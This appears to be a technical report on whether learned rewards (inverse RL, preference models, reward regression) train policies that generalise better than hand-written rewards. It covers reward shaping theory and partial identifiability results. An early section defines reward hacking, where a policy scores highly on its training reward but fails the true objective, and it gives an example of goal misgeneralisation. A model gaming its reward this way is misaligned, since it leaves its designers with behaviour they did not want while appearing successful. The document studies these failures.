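# Do learned rewards train policies that generalise better than hand-specified rewards?

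## What is being compared, and what counts as a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical signal. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, today usually a neural network. Engineers can write the reward as a formula or code (a hand-specified reward), or they can fit a model to labels, demonstrations or human preferences and use its output as the reward (a learned reward). They use both kinds to train robots and language models. It is still an open question which kind produces policies that perform better outside their training environments, partly because researchers have tested at least four different things when studying it.

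### The training reward and the true objective

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state) and a reward function. For a robot arm the state might be the joint angles and the position of a cup, the actions are motor torques, and the dynamics are the physics of arm and cup. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the expected sum of discounted rewards:

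$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the policy and the dynamics, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The environment determines the states, actions and dynamics, but the task designer has to supply the reward and can get it wrong.

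"Reward" can mean either the signal that the training algorithm maximises or the true objective, which is what the designer wants and the standard for judging a policy. The two usually coincide in a simulated benchmark, because the researcher has declared some formula to be the goal, but they differ in a kitchen or a conversation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the training reward but fails the true objective. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. For example, a robot trained with a correct reward, but only with the cup at the left edge of the table, may keep reaching left when the cup has moved.

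In simulation papers, "hand-specified reward" often means the true reward, while in robotics papers it often means an engineer's rough approximation of it. Beating the approximation with a learned reward is a much smaller achievement than beating the true reward.

### From formulas to fitted models

The walker task in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard suite of simulated bodies, has a typical hand-specified reward, which Yu and colleagues describe as rewarding survival and forward movement and penalising control effort. For manipulation tasks, the reward usually combines distance to the target with a success condition. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bowl that has to rest on the plate with the gripper open. The equivalent in language-model training is a verifier, which compares an answer with a reference or runs a program against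 tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is named after this approach. A verifier may be a fixed rule, but developers also use trained models as verifiers, and those count as learned rewards.

Some rewards fall between learned and hand-specified. Systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward prompt a large language model to write the reward code for each task. The reward is a program that an engineer can read, but its content comes from a model trained on a great deal of human text. Rewards based on distance in a learned space are also mixed. People choose the formula (minus the distance between the current state and the goal), and a network learns the space in which to measure that distance.

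The simplest method for fully learned rewards is reward regression. It records the true reward in a number of states and uses supervised learning to train a network to predict it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations instead of recorded rewards. It assumes the demonstrations are good under some unknown reward and searches for that reward. In the common maximum-entropy version, a trajectory $\tau$ (a whole sequence of states and actions) has probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, and the method adjusts $R$ to make the demonstrations likely. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions explain the same demonstrated behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

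Preference methods fit a reward model whose scores reproduce people's preferences between pairs of responses or episodes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy on those scores. Other methods start from vision-language models pretrained on large collections of images and text. Early examples in the survey by Liang and colleagues score how well a camera image matches a description or demonstration of the task. Later ones, such as RoboReward and Robometer, train on robot data that covers many tasks and includes failures.

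A finding about one kind of learned reward need not hold for another. Liang and colleagues sort 114 robot reward methods and find that the same name is used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and expected returns.

### Why the reward is missing after deployment

Interest in the question arose because people can often measure the reward in the laboratory but not afterwards. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an informal essay about this kind of partial supervision, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) drew heavily on it and uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real objective would be something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training episode, so training relies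 on signals that are easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which would miss a mess under the rug.

In the problem they pose, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. They expect that running an ordinary algorithm on only the labelled episodes would be very slow, and they hope to learn almost as quickly as if every episode had a label. One method they propose is to train a model to predict the reward and use it to score the unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for its uncertainty. As a first experiment, they suggest simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

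That version is mostly about scarce labels. If the labelled tenth is a random draw from a single environment, it hardly tests generalisation to new environments. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead split the environments, drawing a labelled set $L$ and an unlabelled set $U$ from an assumed distribution over MDPs. The agent may gather experience in both but can evaluate the reward only in $L$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole distribution. For example, a car might learn on closed courses and then have to drive on highways and city streets. They also mention a robot whose reward may depend on the poses of all the objects around it, which can be tracked in an instrumented laboratory but not in an ordinary home, and a dialogue system whose reward may depend on the user's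 happiness.

Their definition is narrower than the motivation. It assumes that the reward function is the same in every MDP and that $L$ and $U$ come from the same distribution, so it excludes large systematic shifts. Researchers still work on related problems. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use semi-supervised learning for reward shaping in tasks where reward signals are extremely rare. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards that guide learning towards the goal.

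*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a general research programme based on learned rewards. A reward model learns what a user intends from the user's feedback, while an agent trains on the reward model's output. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and lets a developer ask whether a bad result comes from the reward model or the policy. The programme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

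Leike and colleagues were cautious about generalisation. A reward model has to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, because it must encourage the agent to explore good states and avoid bad ones. But machine learning models typically predict well only on inputs like those they were trained on. Unfamiliar states can also make a policy fail, but they consider the problem more severe for the reward model. They add that further training can sometimes fix the policy if the reward model still works.

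Leike and colleagues' worry about approximate reward functions is compatible with an older argument in inverse reinforcement learning, although the two seem to conflict. Arora and Doshi repeat the argument, which comes from Stuart Russell, who helped to found the field. He argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a policy unusable and leave the reward as valid as before. This argument is strongest for a correct reward function, and it applies whether the reward is learned or written by hand. A correct hand-written formula transfers just as well, provided somebody can still compute it in the new environment.

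### Four comparisons

Experiments that seem to address the question differ in what each policy trains on, and where.

| Comparison | One policy | The other policy | What may differ besides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Frozen transfer against retraining | Trains on a hand-specified reward in the old environment and runs unchanged in the new one | Trains in the new environment on a learned reward | Experience of the new environment |
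| (b) True reward against learned reward | Trains in the new environment on the true reward | Trains in the new environment on a learned reward | Nothing, if algorithm, starting policy and amount of experience match |
| (c) Regressed reward against inferred reward | Trains on a reward fitted to known reward values | Trains on a reward inferred from behaviour | Often the data behind the two rewards |
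| (d) Wrong formula against learned reward | Trains on a hand-written reward that is wrong in the new environment | Trains on a learned reward | What each reward's makers knew about the new environment |

Frozen transfer means using a trained policy in a new environment without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study this as "zero-shot policy transfer" in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allowing no training in or data from the test environments. A policy that retrains on a learned reward has trained in the test environment. If it outperforms a frozen policy, the extra training may account for the whole difference, and retraining on a hand-specified reward might have helped just as much. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of further training with the effect of the reward's quality. The result can still matter in practice, because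 a learned reward may be the only one available after deployment, and the policy could not train further without it.

A comparison isolates the effect of the reward only if both policies train in the new environment, from the same starting point and for equally long, one on the true reward and the other on the learned reward. The policy that has the true reward in every environment is called the oracle. In simulations by Finn and colleagues, a policy trained on an inferred reward sometimes outperformed the oracle, which would be expected to do best. Even a clean result is specific to its set-up because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a policy's performance depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together.

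Comparing a reward learned by regression with one learned by inference cannot show that learned rewards are better than hand-specified ones, because both are learned. The two rewards may also be learned from different data. Finn and colleagues used both methods to train policies in the unlabelled environments, but used that experience to improve only the inferred reward.

When the hand-written formula is wrong in the new environment, the comparison depends heavily on how wrong it is, so the choice of formula determines much of the result. A fairer test would let an engineer revise the formula using the same information about the new environment that went into the learned reward.

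### What can be new about an environment

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of environments as a contextual MDP. A context, such as a random seed or a list of physical parameters, stays fixed during an episode and determines the starting states, dynamics, observations and reward. The policy trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, it trains on 200 levels and is tested on levels drawn from the full range. The test levels are new but come from the same distribution as the training levels. Moving a robot policy from a simulator to a real machine changes the distribution and is usually harder.

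Which type of reward is at risk depends on what changes in the environment. A hand-specified formula is least at risk from *changed dynamics*. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies gravity or friction while keeping the reward function fixed. A reward based on distance to the target is still correct when gravity changes, but the policy may fail because the same torques now produce different movements.

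*Changed appearance or layout* can hurt either kind of reward. New colours and camera angles don't affect a formula that uses object coordinates, but they can cause errors in a model that scores images. If a new wall blocks the way, a formula based on straight-line distance to the goal can reward the agent for pressing against the wall. A reward model trained on examples of people walking round obstacles may give better guidance.

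*New tasks* change the reward, so the policy needs some indication of the goal. A hand-specified reward needs a new formula for every task, whereas one learned evaluator can take the instruction as an input. This saves labour but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will score an unfamiliar task well. Benchmarks have neglected this kind of change. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting states and 20 vary the reward, but none varies the reward alone.

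For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the dynamics append that text to the state. A *new prompt domain*, such as medical advice after training on school mathematics, therefore changes the starting states but not the dynamics. The new domain may also lack the reference answers that a rule-based verifier needs.

### How to score the policies

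The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of episodes that meet a fixed criterion. It is easy to interpret, but a near miss counts as a failure. In three of Finn and colleagues' four tasks, success meant reaching within 5 centimetres of the goal position.

Regret, a finer measure, is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the trained policy, both computed under the true reward. Arora and Doshi describe a close relative for inverse reinforcement learning, the inverse learning error $\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat{\pi}_E} \rVert_p$. Here $V^{\pi}$ gives the expected true return of a policy from each state, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $\hat{\pi}_E$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards directly would mislead, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy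 unchanged. Counting the states in which two policies disagree also misleads, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Computing regret requires knowing the true reward, so its use is mostly limited to simulations.

Some papers report the generalisation gap, the return in training environments minus the return in test environments. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

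Open-ended text usually has neither a success criterion nor a known reward, so researchers use a judged win rate. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares two policies' responses to the same prompt. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response, with 50% meaning no difference. The judge is only a stand-in for the true objective. If it shares a bias with the reward model used to train one of the policies, such as favouring long answers, the win rate will overstate how good that policy is.

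## Theory: why a substitute reward can train a better policy than the true one

No policy can have a higher expected true return than the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Yet some of Finn and colleagues' policies outscored an oracle trained on the true reward. Unless this was luck in the measurements, the oracle's training must have fallen short of the optimum. Training can fall short because the agent plans too few steps ahead, gathers too little experience, or has a model of its surroundings that is too crude to represent the best behaviour. With a different reward, the same imperfect training can produce a better policy.

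Designers usually use the same reward function to train a policy and to evaluate it. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis) calls these two roles guidance and evaluation, and a designer can use a different function for each.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice of guiding reward into an optimisation problem of its own. Fix an agent $A$, meaning a learning algorithm with all its settings, and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards. The optimal reward is

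$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $M$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history that results when the agent spends its lifetime in $M$ learning from the candidate reward $r$. $F(h)$ is the score of that history under the true objective, so $r$ affects the score only through the agent's behaviour.

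If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the true reward, the optimal reward does at least as well as the true one by definition. Because $F$ covers the whole lifetime, including the period of learning, a substitute reward can score higher by speeding up learning even if the final policy is no better.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a substitute reward cannot improve an unbounded agent, because such an agent already maximises expected true return. An unbounded agent may still have to learn about its environment, but it makes the best possible use of what it has observed. Real agents fall short of this, and the optimal reward depends on how they fall short.

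Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment is a simple example. The agent lives in a grid with a food box in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. It has to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escapes. In one condition the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so a reward given only for eating provides no guidance during the first half. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one also encouraged opening boxes, by giving a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, so it had already learned how to reach them when the food appeared.

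The reward captured what all six environments have in common (the agent must open boxes before eating), while the agent learned where the boxes were. This division looks promising for generalisation. But the search for the reward used the same six environments as the final evaluation, so the experiment did not test the reward in a new environment.

### Experiments with deliberately limited agents

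Sorg and colleagues ran five experiments, each with an agent that had a known weakness. They gave each agent a reward with a few adjustable terms, simulated the agent with many weights, and kept the weights that produced the highest true return. In four of the experiments, a simulated bird hunts worms in a small maze, building a model of the maze as it goes and planning with that model. The true reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise.

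In the first experiment, the agent was a bird that could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Its maze had three dead-end corridors, one with a worm at the end, and from the worst position the bird had to look eight steps ahead to find any reward. With a shorter horizon, it often found no reward and moved at random. The substitute reward made it explore systematically by adding a recency bonus, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. At depth 0 the bird did no planning, so no reward could help, and from depth 8 upwards the true reward was already optimal. Between those depths the substitute gave a large advantage, at some depths helping as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

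The next three experiments removed the depth limit and damaged the bird's perception or its model instead. These are Sorg and colleagues' results, in worms eaten per step:

| Maze | The bird's limitation | Terms added to the food reward | True reward | Best substitute | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | It sees the worm only when standing on it, and cannot remember which places it has searched | Recency | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
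| Dark room | It cannot tell two dark cells apart | Model error, novelty | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | Its model ignores the link between the worm's position and the wind from a fan | Model error, novelty | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm maze, a bird moving at random ate 0.0060 worms per step, about 700 times as many as the bird given the true reward. The bird with the true reward kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best substitute reward heavily penalised model error, so the bird avoided the room and took the long way round. The scores are long-run averages over 200,000 steps, so faster learning alone does not explain the difference.

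The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was an ordinary Q-learner (an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state) with a coarse approximation of the state space. The true reward was −1 per step until success. Adding a term for the height of the tip, a normal hand-made shaping term, helped at every resolution of this approximation except the coarsest. People devised all the terms in these experiments, and the search only set their weights.

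### Taking the substitute to a new environment

Sorg and colleagues also swapped rewards between the last two mazes. In the windy maze, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step with weights tuned in the dark room, 0.0335 with the true reward, and 0.0806 with weights tuned in the windy maze itself. The substitute reward from the dark room therefore did better than the true one in the clean comparison (b) of the previous section, since both birds learned in the windy maze.

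There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The bird had the same defective kind of model in both mazes, and a penalty for model error suits that defect in any maze. The substitute also included the true reward as one of its terms, so using it in the new maze required detecting each eaten worm. Such a reward would be no use to a robot whose true reward cannot be measured after deployment. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

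Guo and colleagues learned how the substitute, or guidance, reward should change from task to task. Their agent faces a long sequence of tasks. In each one, it starts with a guidance reward, adjusts it by gradient ascent on the true return, and stores the result with the task's true reward. A regression on these pairs predicts a good starting guidance reward for the next task.

Guo and colleagues' first test was a maze with food on one side and a shelter that kept breaking on the other. Tasks differed in the reward for food and the penalty for a broken shelter. The planner looked only two steps ahead, and the guidance reward added a recency term whose weight could be positive or negative. A positive weight made the agent explore when food mattered most, and a negative weight kept it at the shelter when the shelter mattered most. Over 100 sequences of 200 tasks, the agent with the learned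 mapping earned the most true reward, and the agent that planned directly on the true reward earned the least. The agent with the mapping also earned more than the others when they were given the same computing time per decision.

The second test is more relevant to new environments. Guo and colleagues simulated a computer network in which each node chose where to send packets, and changed the true reward, the dynamics, or both between tasks. The learned mapping did best in all three cases, ahead of a method that reused old policies. Guo and colleagues explain the advantage as Russell does, by arguing that a reward specifies what to do but not how, so it can still be useful when the dynamics change.

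That explanation does not fit Guo and colleagues' own method well. A reward chosen to compensate for an agent's weaknesses includes some of the "how", such as exploring more or avoiding a room. When the dynamics varied, they added the dynamics parameters as inputs to the mapping, which makes sense only if the best guidance reward depends on them. Their agent also had the true reward and exact dynamics of every task, but lacked the computing power to plan with them.

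### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Most of the substitutes so far change the agent's ultimate objective. Reward shaping is meant to help the agent learn without changing that objective, but careless shaping changes it anyway. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm gave it a small bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

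Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the standard remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the true reward the term

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. (This $F$ is the shaping term, not the lifetime score from earlier.) The optimal policy for the new reward is then also optimal for the old one. To see why, add up the shaping terms along a path of $H$ steps. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

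$$\gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the same for every plan, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot favour one plan over another. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the other term vanishes as the path gets longer. With $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting point, so the agent no longer gains from them by circling. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the dynamics, any other addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make the optimal policy worse in some environment.

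This guarantee covers optimal policies and implies little about agents that never reach one. For an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead and stops, the term $\gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H)$ does not vanish. Sorg proved that shaping affects how such a planner ranks plans in the same way as adding the value of $\Phi$ at the last state it looks at. The planner then heads for whichever nearby state has the highest potential, which can greatly help or harm its performance.

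### A corridor, with and without a wall

For example, an agent might start in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It moves left or right and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches cell 5, where the episode ends. It looks two steps ahead and breaks ties at random.

From cell 0, the agent's two-move plans reach no further than cell 2, so they all earn zero true reward and the agent moves at random. It can plan a route to the reward only once it reaches cell 3. If a move left from cell 0 leaves it in place, reaching cell 3 takes 12 moves on average, and the whole trip to cell 5 takes 14 instead of the necessary 5. The number of wasted moves grows roughly with the square of the distance to the goal. If the goal were in cell 100, the average trip would take about 9,700 moves.

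Now add shaping with $\Phi(s) = -(5 - s)$ and $\gamma = 1$. The shaping term becomes

$$F(s, s') = -(5 - s') + (5 - s) = s' - s$$

which is +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. From cell 0, two steps right are worth +2 and no other plan is worth more than +1. The agent walks straight to the goal in 5 moves. The substitute has beaten the true reward by a wide margin, without changing the optimal policy.

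Now suppose a wall separates cells 2 and 3, and a second corridor runs alongside the first, joining it only at cells 0 and 5. The potential still depends only on how far right the agent is. The agent can now reach the goal only through the second corridor, but from cell 0 two steps right still look best, so it walks to cell 2, where the wall blocks it. Its best two-move plans from there are to push against the wall twice or to step left and come back, both worth 0. Going back to cell 0 is worth −2. If it steps left to cell 1, its best plan is to return to cell 2 for +1. It therefore never gets back to cell 0 and never reaches the goal.

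Under the true reward the same agent would still wander, but it would eventually reach the second corridor by chance and finish. The substitute therefore does worse than the true reward in the second layout, although it did much better in the first. The theorem of Ng and colleagues holds in both layouts. From cell 2 the full detour takes nine moves and its shaping terms add up to +3, so an agent that could see the whole route would take it. Looking six moves ahead would be enough, because those moves take the agent past the wall in the second corridor and their shaping terms add up to +1.

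A better potential would also fix the problem. If $\Phi$ counted the moves remaining along the open route, the two-step agent would take the second corridor from the start. More generally, Sorg argues that using the optimal value function (the expected return from each state under the best policy) as the potential fully corrects for limited planning depth, provided the planner has no other defects. But anyone who has that function has already solved the environment. The practical case for a learned reward is that it might approximate such a potential in environments nobody has solved.

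### From a better reward that exists to one that somebody finds

A better training reward can exist, but a given method may not find it, and most of the methods in this report are not designed to. To find one, Sorg and colleagues scored each candidate reward by the true return of the agent that learned from it. Reward regression fits the true reward, and a perfect fit would train the same policy as the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains demonstrations, without accounting for the weaknesses of the agent that will later train on it. Either could produce a helpfully shaped reward by accident. Methods that learn intrinsic rewards or evolve shaping terms come closer to solving the optimal reward problem.

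Searching for a reward also takes computing time that could have gone into planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish weak mitigation, where a better reward merely exists, from strong mitigation, where the agent gains even after accounting for the time spent searching. In a small foraging maze, splitting time between planning and improving the reward worked better than planning deeper on the true reward, but only when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. In the board game Othello, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the same search settings, but the benefit still outweighed the extra time. In a taxi-driving task, however, one reward-learning method did well when the agent had a correct model of the environment and badly when it also had to learn the model.

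The benefit of a substitute reward should shrink as optimisers improve, and the evidence mostly agrees. The benefit disappeared at depth 8 in the first maze, and when tasks lasted longer, Guo and colleagues' mapping had a smaller relative advantage over an agent that started afresh. The decline isn't steady, because an agent that acts at random can't use a better reward either. Stronger optimisers may not close the gap in practice, because an agent's limitations depend on its environment, and people give stronger agents harder problems.

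A substitute reward can even become harmful as the agent improves. In one of Sorg's experiments, a Q-learner could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry them across a grid as bait for fish, worth 1 each. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best training reward encouraged eating worms and penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference, because the agent would have too little time left to benefit from fishing. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish. An agent that kept the reward suited to a shorter lifetime and lived longer would go on eating worms indefinitely, however good it became at learning. Potential-based shaping avoids this danger because an agent able to find the optimal policy would find the same one as under the true reward.

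## Theory: when a reward learned in one environment is valid in another

Unlike the substitute rewards in the previous section, which were deliberately different from the true reward, a reward inferred from behaviour can differ from it by accident. The difference may not be apparent until the environment changes.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They relied on Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, and added that a reward describes the task more succinctly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of learning a reward from one car's driving in one city and using it to train another car in another city.

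But inverse reinforcement learning returns only one of many rewards that explain the driving. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is a problem only if those functions lead to different results in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most kinds of data does no harm when training an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. In a different environment, two rewards that favoured the same actions in the original one can favour opposite actions.

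Most of the theorems below assume that the agent finds an optimal policy for whatever reward it trains on, unlike the limited agents of the previous section. Under this assumption, a policy trained on a learned reward can at best do as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Two rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the expert is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their values. Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of this expert's policy leaves two kinds of ambiguity about its reward. One is potential shaping, since adding the term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ from the previous section to the reward would leave this expert's behaviour unchanged too.

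The other kind, which they call $S'$-redistribution, arises because an action can lead to several different next states. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ may depend on which next state $s'$ occurs, but the expert has to choose before it knows, so only the average affects its choice. Changing the reward makes no difference to its behaviour as long as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right]$$

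stays the same for every state $s$ and action $a$. Here $\tau$ stands for the dynamics of the training environment.

For example, an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or a gamble that leads to one of two states with probability 0.5 each. The true reward is 1 in both states. A learning algorithm infers 3 for one state and −1 for the other. Both rewards give the gamble an average of 1, so both favour it over the sure 0.5, and no amount of watching the expert could tell them apart. Now the odds change to 0.1 for the first state and 0.9 for the second. Under the true reward the gamble is still worth 1, but under the learned reward it is worth

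$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

and an agent trained on the learned reward takes the sure 0.5. It has made the wrong choice, although the reward it trained on explained the expert perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward $R_1$, training dynamics $\tau_1$, new dynamics $\tau_2$ and function $L(s,a)$, some reward $R_2$ has the same averages as $R_1$ under $\tau_1$ but has average $L(s,a)$ under $\tau_2$ for every state and action whose dynamics changed. For each such state and action, the values of $R_2$ must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old probabilities and one for the new. These equations always have a common solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. So wherever the dynamics changed, the data place essentially no constraint on what the learned reward favours.

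The same thing can happen without randomness. If a door stays locked throughout training, walking through it is impossible, so any reward for doing so fits the data. Once somebody unlocks the door, the agent acts on a reward value that the training data did not constrain.

Skalse and Abate (2024) give a stronger version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new environment's dynamics differ at all from the original's, even in a single state, there are always two rewards that fit the data but are at the maximum distance from each other in the new environment.

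A tiny change can matter so much because the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards. In the gamble, with rewards of 3 and −1, the agent keeps choosing correctly until the probability of the first state drops below 0.375. If that probability only falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the gamble is still worth 0.96 under the learned reward. For it to be worth −0.6, the learned rewards would have to be 81 and −79. Limiting the size of rewards restores some protection against small changes, though not against large ones.

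Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem when the learned reward includes potential shaping. Suppose a detour passes through one intermediate state and has a true reward of zero, while the alternative gives an immediate reward of 0.5. Training uses a discount factor of 0.9, and the shaping potential is 10 in the intermediate state and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward therefore gives +9 for entering that state and −10 for leaving it on the next step, so the detour is correctly worth $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. If an engineer reuses the reward with a discount factor of 0.8, the detour is worth $9 - 0.8 \times 10 = 1$ and the agent takes it. Skalse and Abate prove that data that leave the shaping ambiguous can't guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any other discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

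### Data that show outcomes

Preference data can avoid the redistribution problem that affects data about an expert's choices, because the person giving the preference sees which outcome occurred. Somebody who compares two recordings of the gamble, one for each outcome, would be indifferent under the true rewards of 1 and 1, but would strongly prefer the first under 3 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short fragments of behaviour and make random errors of a known kind, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. Comparisons of whole episodes determine slightly less, because they cannot rule out some potential shaping.

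People's choices between outcomes reveal more about the reward when they sometimes make mistakes. If they never do, their answers give only the order of the outcomes. Knowing that someone ranks a good outcome above a sure thing, and the sure thing above a bad outcome, doesn't settle whether an even gamble between the good and bad outcomes is worth taking over the sure thing. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, the error rate also shows how far apart the outcomes are. Real preference data rarely include a reliable error rate for each pair, so the theorem describes a best case.

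Of all the methods, reward regression leaves the least ambiguity about the reward on recorded transitions, so it should beat reward inference if only identifiability mattered. However, it requires someone to measure the reward, and the reward on unrecorded transitions remains undetermined, as in the locked-door example. The simulation experiments in the next section measure how well inferred rewards transfer in practice.

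### Rewards that depend only on the state

Redistribution disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state. Many researchers therefore use rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, but this is less safe than it looks. Skalse and Abate point out that within this class, a learned reward can still differ from the true one by

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s)$$

This is a shaping term that has the training dynamics built into it.

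The corridor from the previous section shows how that goes wrong. Its shaping reward gives +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. During training, this is identical to a reward of +1 for *pressing* right and −1 for pressing left. If someone then swaps the controls, an agent trained on the first reward learns the new controls and still walks to the goal, while an agent trained on the second keeps pressing right, collects +1 each time, and never leaves the left-hand end of the corridor.

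Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to separate the task from the shaping. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A policy learns to imitate the expert, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's moves from the expert's. In the version meant for transfer, the discriminator computes a score

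$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

and estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as $e^{f} / (e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s))$. The term $h$ is there to absorb the shaping. After training, the engineer discards $h$ and keeps $g$, which depends only on the state, as the reward for new environments. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and its states are suitably connected, a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

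The first condition rules out many ordinary rewards. For example, the standard walker reward penalises control effort, which depends on the action, so no function of position alone can express it. Skalse and Abate argue more generally that restricting the class of rewards helps only if the true reward is in the class and the algorithm always returns a member of it. An engineer must therefore know something about the true reward before choosing the class.

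### Experts in more than one environment

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics. A reward for pressing right explains the behaviour of an expert in the normal corridor but not of one whose controls are swapped. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Rolland and colleagues worked out in 2022 exactly when two environments are enough.

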